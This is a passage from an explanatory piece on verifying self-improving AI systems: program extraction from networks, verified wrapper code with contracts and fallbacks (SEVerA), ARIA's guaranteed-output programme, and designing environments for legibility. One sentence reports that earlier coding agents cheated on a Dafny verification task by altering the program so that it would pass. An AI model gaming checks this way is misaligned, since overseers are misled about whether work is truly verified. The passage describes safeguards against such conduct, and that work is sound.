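Replacing a network with a program is itself an upgrade, so the gate needs a specification to check the program against. Binary addition can be specified without referring to the network, which is why a proof was possible. For an ability such as scientific judgement, the gate may have only the old network to check the program against, and requiring identical answers would preserve the network's mistakes.

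Extraction may add little where a full specification exists, because an AI may be able to write the program directly, as GPT-4 Turbo did for nearly half of the MIPS tasks. Extraction is most useful when a network has discovered a new method whose results are easy to specify, such as a faster way to sort. Without a full specification, readable code can still help a system find faults or prove narrow safety properties.

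### Verified code around unverified weights

A system can leave the network as it is and verify only the code that uses the network's answers. For example, a network might propose a sorted version of a list, and a small verified program would check that the numbers are in order and that none are missing or added. If the proposal fails, the program runs the network again, and after a few failures it sorts the list itself with insertion sort, so the result is always correct, however bad the network is.

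*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to agents that write and improve their own programs. Each time such a program calls a model, a wrapper checks the output against a specification, called a contract. If the model keeps failing, the wrapper uses a fallback that provably meets the contract. The proof holds for every input and every possible setting of the model's weights, so further training doesn't invalidate it. For these contracts, the work needed to prove compliance depends on the surrounding code and doesn't grow with the network's size.

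The restrictions didn't make the agents less useful in the researchers' tests. In one task, the agents had to add annotations to a program so that Dafny could verify it. Earlier agents had sometimes cheated by changing the program, which the contract prevents. SEVerA's agents succeeded on 97.0% of these problems, compared with 86.9% for the best alternative. Banerjee and colleagues think the contracts helped by ruling out bad candidates early in the search.

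But a contract doesn't guarantee a good answer. Banerjee and colleagues note that many programs meet their specifications while being nearly useless. In a test of airline customer service, SEVerA's agent never broke the formal rules but completed only 52.6% of the tasks. The guarantee that an answer meets its contract also relies on checkers that people supply and trust.

The British research agency ARIA has a similar aim for the things AI produces. Its *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* envisages AI-made code, chip designs and control systems that come with quantitative guarantees. A self-improving AI could accept such products from a network it can't verify if it could check the guarantees.

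The computer scientist Adam Chlipala suggests designing intelligent systems and their proofs together. *Codesign for Legibility to AI and Everyone Else* extends the idea to the system's surroundings. A learning system usually improves its model of the world, but it could also make the world easier to model. For example, a warehouse robot may need a large neural network to recognise products on a shelf. If the owner puts a barcode on every product, the robot can identify them with a short program that engineers can verify. Each change like this leaves less work for the unverified network. This approach helps less with tasks such as diagnosing patients, where nobody can redesign what the AI has to understand.
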